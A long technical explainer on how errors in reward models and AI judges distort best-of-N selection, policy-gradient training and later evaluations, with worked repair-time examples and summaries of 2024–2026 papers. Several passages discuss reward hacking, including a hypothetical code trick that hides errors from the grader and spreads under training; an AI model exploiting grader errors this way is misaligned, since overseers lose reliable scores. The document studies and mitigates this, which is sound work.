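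Measuring the tail excess takes a fair number of expensive labels. With 100 labels for top-scoring answers and 100 for random ones, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points if roughly half the answers are correct. That is precise enough to detect the tail excess of the worst reward models on MBPP+, but not that of Eurus, which was only −1.4 points.

Another remedy is soft selection, which picks an output at random but gives higher-scoring outputs a better chance. In the PPE tests, a version based on score ranks gained 9.2 points in the same six combinations, as much as the cap did. Soft selection can do worse than a cap when it uses raw scores. In the two-type example with very many candidates, weights that grow exponentially with the score yield a good output at most 54% of the time, compared with 59% for a hard cap of three candidates.

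Pessimistic selection, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses weights that grow only linearly with the score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, combine exponential and linear weights, choosing between them for each prompt without any labels:

1. The method draws N outputs and scales their rewards r to run from 0 to 1.
2. It looks at the highest rewards, about √N of them, and estimates how closely outputs crowd towards the maximum. The estimate, κ, is large when many outputs have nearly the highest possible reward.
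3. It sets α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ over the prompts.
4. It picks an output at random with weights (1 + (α − 1) × r / λ)^(1 / (α − 1)), where λ controls how strongly to favour high rewards.

The weights become exponential as α approaches 1 and are linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, exponential weights make an output with the maximum reward 148 times as likely to win as one with half that reward, while linear weights make it only 1.8 times as likely.

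Hsu and colleagues tested this on maths and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates. In the cases they plot, accuracy rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-N, and stopped improving early under linear weights. Their method reached higher accuracy than linear weights and avoided the fall. They warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

A method that uses only scores can't distinguish between opposite patterns of quality that produce the same scores. If the good and bad outputs in the two-type example exchanged their score distributions, the overall distribution would stay the same, but nearly all the top-scoring outputs would be good. Hsu and colleagues also use "heavy tail" to mean many rewards near the maximum, while *Whether or Where?* uses it to mean extreme errors. In the PPE tests, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting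 where a cap would help, but this didn't test Hsu's method, which needs a fixed maximum reward that the data lacked.

Robot control gives further evidence that these remedies depend on the type of error. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator then predicted each sequence's result and chose the best. The researchers deliberately added errors to this second simulator, such as 10 cm of noise in object positions.

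Over all 60 task settings, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, or to 49.8% with error-free predictions. But on one task, handing over a soda, going from 5 to 75 candidates reduced safe completions from 50% to 10%. The researchers chose this task to illustrate the problem and ran ten attempts per setting.

They also tried choosing only among movements that the second simulator predicted to be safe. Unsafe choices at the same decision points still increased from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75. A safety filter that uses the same predictions can't catch these mistakes.

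Soft selection with 75 candidates raised safe completions by 4 to 5 points when the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly, but by only about 1 point with noisy positions. Khattar and colleagues also recalibrated the weights given to safety and task progress. This helped in one group of tasks involving simulated people, but it made results worse across the held-out tasks when the arm responded too weakly.

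### How large an error the winner can have

Picking the highest-scoring output favors outputs the grader has overestimated, even if the grader is right on average at every true value. If 100 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations of the noise too high. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove that this average overestimate is at most 2σ√(log N) for N candidates, if the errors average to zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They study models that stand in for experiments in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, but the result also applies to graders.

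One experiment tested how large an error can be before selection fails. It started with perfect scores for 12,000 candidates in an artificial search problem, then raised the scores of a chosen share of them by a fixed amount. Selection from 100 random candidates passed if the researchers could certify that the winner's true value was within 5% of the range of true values from the best candidate's at least 90% of the time.

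Overestimates smaller than the tolerance did no harm, however many there were. This follows from the set-up, because if the winner scores at least as high as the best candidate and its score is too high by less than the tolerance, its true value must be within the tolerance of the best. Selection failed once overestimates reached about 1.2 to 2.3 times the tolerance, or 6% to 12% of the range. This limit changed little as the share of overrated candidates varied about a hundredfold.

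The exact figures may not apply to language-model judges, whose errors vary in size and go in both directions. The test is also conservative, because it penalizes the grader for some candidates the grader would have picked correctly.

After selection failed, Ma and Zhao replaced wrong scores with true values, starting from the highest scores. Selection passed again after 50 to 530 corrections. When they corrected candidates at random, selection still failed after 6,400 corrections.

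They recommend checking a grader in the same way, by repeatedly drawing a set of candidates, letting the grader choose, and labeling the winner. If none of about 300 winners is seriously overrated, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of winners are. Labels for random outputs are much less informative. If the grader seriously overrates 1% of outputs, the chance that the highest-scoring of 100 is one of them could be as high as 63% or close to zero, depending on where those outputs fall in the ranking. In one of their tests, two models overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates, but with 1,000 candidates to choose from, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did.

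### Certifying a whole best-of-N curve

A team often plots accuracy against N and picks the highest point. This favours values of N that did well by chance, so the team needs a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate that for 100 questions and every N from 1 to 64, a standard fixed design needs 192,000 generated answers to achieve a band of ±3.1 percentage points with 95% confidence.

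It needs far fewer labels than answers. If a team draws 64 answers one after another, the winner changes only when a new answer beats all the earlier ones. The k-th answer does so with probability 1/k if no scores tie, so the expected number of labels is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 = 4.7

The fixed design has 3,000 such sequences and about 14,200 labels. Labeling takes little effort if a program can check the answers. The experts in *GDPval* took over an hour for each comparison, and at that rate the labels would be about seven years' work for one person.

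Sarkar and Baichoo reduce the number of answers needed by drawing two independent sequences for every question in each round. Disagreements between the two winners show how much the result varies on the same question. The method can then leave out differences between questions, which account for about three quarters of the variance at N = 64. It also stops generating long sequences once the estimates for large N are precise enough. On 100 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, it certified the curve with 79,133 answers. Without ties, that number of answers still implies at least about 5,900 labels.

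A team with few labels can avoid most of this labeling by fixing N in advance. It then needs to label only the winners, and about 980 winners from randomly chosen prompts give the same precision for that one value of N. A small N may be enough, since across 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve was already within 3.1 points of its best value at N = 10.

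## Training a model on a reward with uneven error

In best-of-N selection, a team can limit the damage from grader errors by drawing fewer candidates. The damage is harder to limit in training, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and the next update builds on that change. Training also depends on both the order of the scores and the distances between them, so some errors that are harmless in best-of-N matter in training.

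### How a score becomes an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In a policy-gradient method, the policy samples outputs, a grader gives each one a reward, and the training program changes the policy's parameters in this direction:

update = average of (reward × the parameter change that makes the output more likely)

An output with twice the reward has twice the pull. Over many updates, this raises the average reward.

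Suppose a team uses the grader from the repair example to train a coding agent. The reward for each change is the negative of the grader's estimate of its repair time. The agent can take a cautious approach, which always leaves a middle-band fault, or a risky one, which leaves a low-band fault 53% of the time and a high-band fault 47% of the time.

| Way of working | Mean estimated repair time | Mean true repair time |
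|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Risky | 38.2 | 49.0 |

Training on the grader's estimates favours the risky way, even though the risky way's faults take longer to repair. If the team first replaces each estimate with the true mean of its band, training favours the cautious way. This correction keeps the bands in the same order, so it would not affect best-of-N.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that a reward model's success in best-of-N selection can be a poor guide to its success in training. They compared two reward models that score coding agents' attempts to fix software problems. Using the models to pick the best of several attempts raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the scores were used as training rewards, one model produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The successful model's scores were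 about three times better calibrated, but it was also better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, so calibration may not be the whole explanation.

Many methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's outputs. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). If β is 20 minutes and one change's estimate is 30 minutes lower than another's, the factor for the first change is 4.5 times as large. Doubling every reward raises this to 20 times, as does halving β.

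### What group normalisation removes

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the advantages for four code changes whose true repair times are 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes.

| Estimated repair times | Error | Advantages |
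|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 90 | None | +0.97, +0.65, 0.00, −1.62 |
| 8, 16, 32, 72 | All 20% too low | +0.97, +0.65, 0.00, −1.62 |
| 26, 32, 44, 74 | Compression | +0.97, +0.65, 0.00, −1.62 |
| 10, 20, 40, 10 | Last one 80 minutes too low | +0.82, 0.00, −1.63, +0.82 |

Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a scale factor that all four answers share. Neither step removes an error that affects only one answer. In the last row, the policy learns to produce more changes like the worst one. The error also affects the other three advantages, because it alters the mean and the standard deviation.

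Normalisation can also magnify noise. If four changes would each take 20 minutes to repair and the grader estimates 19, 20, 20 and 21, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These meaningless differences affect the policy almost as strongly as the difference between 10 and 90 minutes.

### Down-weighting uncertain answers

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose giving less weight to answers that the reward model can't score reliably. Their method, UARM, has five steps:

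1. It trains the reward model to predict a range of quantiles for each answer's label, and uses the median as the reward.
2. It uses held-out labels to choose intervals that should contain, for example, 90% of labels.
3. It converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance.
4. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the rewards in the group. What remains is the signal variance, an estimate of the real differences between answers.
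5. It calculates each advantage as

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

The first fraction is the reliability ratio, which earlier served to correct classical error.

Suppose the noise in the last row of the table has a standard deviation of 4 minutes for the first three changes and 20 for the last. The group variance is 150 and the average noise variance is 112, so the signal variance is 38. The advantages become +1.14, 0, −2.28 and +0.14. UARM removes most of the undeserved reward for the worst change. However, it penalises the 40-minute change, whose correct advantage is zero, even more than before, because the wrong estimate still counts fully in the group mean.

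The paper's illustration has the same problem. Its prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8.0, a padded one gets 20.0, and the group mean is 9.0. Ordinary normalisation gives the two answers advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. UARM would bring the padded answer's advantage close to zero, but the good answer's reward would remain below the mean, so training would still discourage it.

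For normal noise, the method also overestimates the noise variance by a factor of four, because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 when that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The formula assumes classical error, but intervals from a model that predicts labels describe how labels vary around the reward, which is closer to Berkson error. If the error is purely Berkson, shrinking the rewards biases training against answers whose quality is hard to predict. Shrinking them may still be a sensible precaution where the highest scores are the least trustworthy.

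Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three public datasets of rated answers, using only the half of the test answers with the least estimated uncertainty. It explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 99% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. So the intervals help identify reliable scores. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, but they didn't train a policy in the reported experiments.

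### Estimating noise from a few clean labels

Errors can also come from the labels used to train the reward model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate how often the labels are wrong, allowing this to vary from answer to answer. The labels are yes-or-no, so each answer has two error rates:

- μ is the chance that a good answer has a bad label.
- ν is the chance that a bad answer has a good label.

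A network predicts both rates for each answer, and CleanRM uses them to recover an estimate of the true label:

recovered label = (observed label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to single answers. To train the network, CleanRM matches answers and their recovered labels with a small set of answers that have trusted labels. It adjusts the error rates to minimise the difference between matched answers, counting both their labels and their contents.

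The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Let L₁ be the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction, if the true label is good, and L₀ the loss if it is bad. For an observed good label, the corrected loss is

((1 − ν) × L₁ − μ × L₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

and for an observed bad label it is

((1 − μ) × L₀ − ν × L₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, these come to 1.5 L₁ − 0.5 L₀ and 1.17 L₀ − 0.17 L₁. A good answer gets a good label 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so its average corrected loss is exactly L₁. This works only if the error rates are right and add up to less than 1. As their sum approaches 1, small mistakes in the rates have large effects on the corrected loss, as with the original Rogan-Gladen correction.

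The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied between answers. The table gives R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that each reward model explained. A model with a negative R² predicted those labels less accurately than always guessing their mean would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
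| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best alternative method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing error rates to vary accounted for about 46% of the improvement on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with GRPO using CleanRM scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.665 without the correction and 0.749 with the best alternative.

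These results come from simulated label errors and a clean set drawn at random from the same data. Because the method matches whole distributions, a clean set of mostly difficult or severe cases could bias the estimated error rates. CleanRM also corrects only the labels, so the reward model can still misscore unfamiliar outputs.

When noise is uneven, using a filter that assumes it is even can be worse than using no filter. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on preferences between pairs of movements. In some tests, wrong preferences were more likely when the two movements looked alike. A method designed to filter out uniform noise did worse in most settings than methods with no filter.

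### Rounding rewards into levels

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rewarding of meaningless differences. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8.

Their method groups answers with similar rewards:

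1. It scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units each time, and uses the variation between runs as an estimate of the noise.
2. For each pair of answers, it calculates the probability that their rewards differ by less than a tolerance Δ, assuming normal noise.
3. It groups answers so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
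4. It ranks the groups by mean reward and uses each group's rank as the reward for its answers.

For Skywork, Δ was 10 and the threshold was 80%. The researchers chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts.

This rule can behave oddly when noise is uneven, because it groups two answers only if their rewards are likely enough to be close, and noise lowers that likelihood. If two answers have rewards 7 points apart and each has noise with a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the rewards are close is 86%, so the method can group them. If their rewards are identical but the standard deviation is 6, the probability is only 76%, so the method puts them in different groups and gives them different rewards. Ranks also discard the size of the differences. In the repair example, the ranks would be evenly spaced, like the original estimates of 10, 40 and 70, so training would still favour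 the risky way of working.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, using three runs for each setting. They tested the policies on three benchmarks, which gave 24 comparisons between the levels and the original rewards. The levels did better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties.

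In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed. The standard deviation was 28.3 points, so the fall didn't count as significant. Some of the largest gains over the original rewards came from avoiding a loss of accuracy. With the reward model ArmoRM and the same penalty, the model scored 47.2% before training, 20.8% after training on the original rewards, and 45.1% after training on levels.

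The mathematical argument for levels assumes that noise has the same variance regardless of quality, which the researchers say is unlikely in practice.

### Adding audits to the reward

A team can also correct the reward with trusted labels collected during training. Suppose it audits each output with probability q, which means getting a trusted label for it. The audited reward applies the inverse weighting used earlier for averages:

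- if the team doesn't audit the output, reward = proxy score
- if it does, reward = proxy score + gap / q

For any one output, the average over the random choice of whether to audit is

(1 − q) × score + q × (score + gap / q) = score + gap = true value

The update is an average of rewards multiplied by parameter changes, so for a fixed policy, the average update is the same as if each output's reward were its true value. Like the correction for averages, this requires random audits and labels that are right on average.

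The drawback is noise. Auditing 5% of outputs multiplies each observed gap by 20 and adds this variance to the reward:

variance = q × (1 − q) × (gap / q)² = gap² × (1 − q) / q = 19 × gap²

If the grader scores a high-band fault at 70 minutes but the repair really takes 94, the audited estimate is 550 minutes 5% of the time and 70 otherwise. This averages 94 but has a standard deviation of 105. Over all changes in the repair example, the audits add a variance of about 2,800 squared minutes, nearly five times the variance of the true repair times. Auditing 2.7% of the low band, 8.8% of the middle and 31% of the high uses the same number of labels on average but reduces the added variance to about 1,000 squared minutes.

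Group normalisation can undo the correction. In the last row of the earlier table, the grader gave the fourth change an estimate of 10 minutes instead of 90. An audit with q = 0.05 raises this to 10 + 20 × 80 = 1,610 minutes, but it also raises the group's standard deviation from 12 to 687, so the advantage falls only to −1.73. Without an audit, the advantage is +0.82. The average is

0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × (−1.73) = +0.69

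Training would therefore still encourage the worst change, even though the rewards are unbiased. Dividing by the standard deviation of the original scores, which doesn't depend on the audits, avoids this problem. Capping very large rewards would bring the bias back.

Audits also take a lot of expert time over a long training run. Auditing 5% of a million outputs takes 50,000 labels, or about 25 years of one expert's work at an hour per label. If a program can check outputs, a team can audit all of them. Shum and colleagues ran tests on every attempt and added 1 to the reward model's score if the attempt passed. The scores lay between 0 and 1, so a passing attempt could never earn less than a failing one. The resulting policy solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on test results alone.

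### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

Suppose the starting model's outputs get a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it raises the chance of a reward above some very high t to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, however high t is.

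| t | New chance of a reward above t | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

With a larger t, the policy can get the same increase in reward while staying closer to the starting model. If true values are light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting model has almost the same average true value, so the extra reward comes almost entirely from errors. With normally distributed rewards, getting the same increase instead requires a larger KL divergence as t grows, roughly 5t.

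The proof assumes that the average reward is finite at the start and that the reward depends only on the finished output. It shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large, in which case the true value might improve. They also prove that if true values have no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit.

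Uneven noise breaks the independence assumption. In the paper's example, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and scores include normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4 only when the true value is between −1 and 1. As the required score rises, almost all the outputs that reach it come from the noisy range, so their average true value stays bounded. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach the required score.

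The researchers examined two reward models to see whether real rewards have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with extremely high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

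This suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't establish them, because the tests measured rewards rather than gaps, and 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million outputs. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true quality fell under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between errors and true values was the cause. In the later tests in *Whether or Where?*, six of 13 reward models gave their top scores to programs that were worse than average, although those tests didn't measure the tails of the errors.

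A reward with a fixed maximum can't have a heavy upper tail, but the cap can hide real differences. If a team caps estimated repair times at 120 minutes, the agent receives the same penalty for a fault that takes 2,000 minutes to repair as for one that takes 120.

### Why old labels stop fitting

A correction measured before training is based on the starting model's outputs. Training changes the mix of scores, so the overall mean gap soon goes out of date. In the repair example, the gap starts at +1.3 minutes but becomes −1 minute if the agent learns to leave only low-band faults.

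In practice, training changes habits that affect many outputs at once, and some of those habits raise scores without improving quality, which can make a calibration curve inaccurate. In principle, the curve could last longer, because the best policy under a KL penalty changes each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The mix of outputs at each score would then stay the same, and so would their average true value.

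Suppose 1% of the changes with a score of 10 use a trick that hides errors from the grader. These take 108 minutes to repair and the others take 8, so the average is 9. Training encourages the trick because it gives a score of 10 to changes that would otherwise have scored 70. If the trick's share rises to 20%, the average true repair time at a score of 10 becomes 28 minutes. The old curve still gives 9, and a hundred old labels at that score would include only about one example of the trick. If the team audited 50 of the new changes with that score, about ten would use the trick.

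Labels from the current policy aren't always enough. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on attempts by the coding model under evaluation, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture of the two. The mixture was best at separating successes from failures for both coding models. For the smaller one, the average difference between predicted and actual success rates was 0.148 with its own attempts, 0.113 with Claude's and 0.033 with the mixture. For the larger one, the difference was smallest with its own attempts, at 0.067, compared with 0.145 with Claude's and 0.082 with the mixture. Shum and colleagues didn't test refreshing the labels as a policy changed.

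Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, used fresh results to change rewards during training. One model wrote code and another decided whether to flag it as wrong. After each round of training, the researchers paused the updates, measured how often each outcome occurred on new attempts, and used the results to choose the next set of rewards and penalties. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best baselines. The experiment supports adjusting rewards as behaviour changes. It is only indirect evidence for refreshing trusted labels, because the researchers changed the rewards and penalties for each outcome and didn't re-estimate a grader's errors.

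## When a correction fails on new data, models or graders

Teams usually measure a correction on one set of outputs and apply it to later ones. Training is only one of the things that can make it go out of date. Users may send harder tasks, the team may switch to another model, or the grader's provider may update it. Three things can change as a result:

- The mix of outputs changes if, for example, large faults become more common, while outputs with a given score keep the same average true value.
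- The relation between score and truth changes if a given score starts to go with a different true value, perhaps because a new coding agent's errors are harder to see.
- The grader changes if it starts giving the same output a different score.

Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these changes. If the mean estimated repair time rises by nine minutes, the faults may be larger, or the grader may be giving higher estimates for the same faults.

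### A changed mix of faults

Suppose the shares of the three bands in the repair example change, while the scores, gaps and noise inside each band stay the same.

| Band | Old share | New share | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 60% | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 15% | 25% | 40 | 46 |
| High | 5% | 15% | 70 | 94 |

The new means are

Mean score = 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.15 × 70 = 26.5 minutes

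True mean = 0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 46 + 0.15 × 94 = 31.0 minutes

The mean gap has grown from 1.3 to 4.5 minutes, although the grader makes the same errors in each band as before. Adding the old shift of 1.3 gives 27.8 minutes, which is 3.2 too low. The old proportional factor of 1.07 gives 28.5. Correcting band by band gives 31.0, the true mean. The old straight line gives 30.9, but this is partly luck. It is too high for the middle band and too low for the high band, and the two errors nearly cancel in this mix.

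A team can also reuse its old labels by weighting each one by its band's new share divided by the old share. The weights are 0.75, 1.67 and 3, and the weighted mean gap is 4.5 minutes. These weights are reliable because the team can count the scores in each band. Darmon and colleagues caution that weights from a model of how outputs came to have labels can be much more variable. They check the weights with the effective sample size:

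effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 100 old random labels this is 76, which is too high because the formula leaves out uneven noise. Only about five of the 100 labels come from the high band, where the noise is widest, and each of those now counts three times. The corrected average has a standard error of 2.8 minutes, so the 100 old labels give about as precise an average as 36 new ones sampled by share.

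Labeling a random sample of the new outputs makes PPI unbiased again, whichever of the three changes happened, provided the current grader also scored those outputs. With 50 new labels, the standard error is 2.7 minutes, slightly less than the 3.2-minute error from keeping the old shift.

### Which relation has to stay the same

A calibration curve transfers to new outputs if the average true value at each score stays the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction transfers if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When the share of valid outputs changes, an imperfect judge generally can't meet both conditions.

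In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Half the answers in the test set were correct, but the share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. The table gives the estimates their settings imply, ignoring sampling error, each of which should be 50%.

| Method | 25% correct in labelled set | 50% correct | 75% correct |
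|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Labels alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| PPI | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Calibration curve | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

PPI fails because the mean gap depends on the share of correct answers. In a labelled set with 75% correct, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out, so PPI makes no correction. The calibration curve does even worse, because half of the answers the judge accepts are correct in the first labelled set and 90% in the last, and neither figure matches the test set. PPI++ with the best weight gives the same estimates as the curve here, so tuning the weight increases the bias. In the repair example, tuning reduces the bias because the true values at each score stayed the same.

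The right correction therefore depends on what caused the change. Filtering out low-scoring code shifts the mix of scores but not the true values at each remaining score, so the calibration curve still works. If a model gets more answers right, but its right and wrong answers look much like before, the judge's error rates stay the same and the Rogan-Gladen correction works.

Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates realistic because teams normally use the same judge and instructions on both sets. This reasoning is less convincing if a better model also makes subtler mistakes, which the judge would catch less often. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which requires enough labels for both correct and incorrect answers in each group.

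*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a similar comparison on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the test pairs, and the researchers varied that share in the labelled set. When the share was 30% or 70%, the calibration method was off by 14 percentage points in either direction, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The experiment kept the judge's error rates the same by design, so it confirms that Rogan-Gladen's correction works under that condition but doesn't show how often real changes meet it. When the two sets matched, Rogan-Gladen's typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the calibration method. A team that can label a random sample of new outputs therefore has little reason to use Rogan-Gladen, since its labelled set would match the new data.

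### Testing a correction on another model

Two models can answer identical prompts and still differ in how their scores relate to the truth, because their answers have different styles and faults. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Five systems, which the paper calls policies, answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose labelled answers provided the correction
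- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers.

GPT-4.1 nano scored the answers. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, supplied the labels.

In 50 repeated runs, the 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true average. The raw averages had a typical error of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the intervals were too narrow because they allowed only for sampling error. Calibration reduced the typical error to 0.023, but intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% when the researchers added the mean remaining gap on the labelled answers and refitted the curve in each bootstrap sample. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, on which the researchers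 expected the correction to fail.

To check whether the correction works for another system, the team gets labels for some of that system's answers and averages the remaining gaps (label minus corrected score). This average estimates the error in the system's corrected mean. The paper recommends 50 to 200 labels for each system. If the average differs reliably from zero, the team should either refit the correction or stop reporting absolute values for that system.

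Three of the four other systems passed. The unhelpful system failed because its corrected scores were far too high, with a mean remaining gap of −0.31. It still ranked last, so a team interested only in the ranking would have reached the right conclusion. A separate test on programming tasks showed a subtler failure when GPT-4o mini judged its own code, with a mean remaining gap of −0.065.

A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect, but passing the test is weak evidence when there are few labels. In the repair example with the new mix, the gaps that remain after correcting each band have a standard deviation of 17 minutes. With 100 random labels, an error in the mean would have to be about 4.7 minutes or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The interval for the remaining gap is therefore more informative than a pass or fail.

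The test can also miss errors that cancel. Suppose low-band faults now take 12 minutes to repair instead of 9, and high-band faults take 82 instead of 94. With the new shares, the low band makes the old corrections 1.8 minutes too low on average, and the high band makes them 1.8 minutes too high. The mean remaining gap is therefore zero, although the corrections are wrong for three quarters of the changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests checking the remaining gaps separately in each tenth of the scores when such errors matter.

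A new system may also produce scores outside the labelled range, where isotonic regression repeats its value at the nearest end of the range. The paper treats it as a warning sign if more than 5% of scores fall outside the range.

### New versions of a grader

Sunkavalli made five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a grader, using the 977 Portuguese essays. Positive numbers mean the newer version gave higher marks.

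| Old version | New version | Change in mean mark (points in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next, so a team can't predict the effect of an update from the previous one. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good groups of students, the second group would appear to have done 133 points worse. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, but a single correction could still be off by about 13 points either way.

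Detecting a new version takes fewer essays than correcting it. Sunkavalli's check has both versions score the same essays, so that differences in essay quality cancel out, and tests whether the average difference in scores is zero. With 20 essays, the check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts. It needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point shift reliably.

The check needs the old version's scores but no human scores. During the study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. A team that waits for an update before choosing its test essays may find the old version is no longer available.

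New instructions can change a grader as much as a new model can. When judges gave the same essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. The judges all ran on one hosting platform, so changes in how it ran the models may have caused some of the differences between versions. The tests of monitoring and correction were exploratory.

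A random sample of 20 outputs can miss a change that affects only large faults. If an update lowers the grader's estimates in the high band from 70 minutes to 50 and leaves the other bands alone, the mean under the original mix falls by just one minute. About 36% of random samples of 20 would contain no high-band outputs. Choosing test outputs from every band avoids this.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

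A team that monitors a live system with a grader faces a harder problem when scores fall, because either the system or the grader may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of outputs that already have human labels:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside about 200 anchors and measures the judge's mean gap on them.
2. A cheap judge scores every new output and a stronger one scores a sample of them. The method bets against the claim that quality has stayed at its usual level, and it raises a quality alarm if those bets win enough.
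3. After every five new outputs, the stronger judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. A second set of bets tests whether its mean gap on the anchors has changed.
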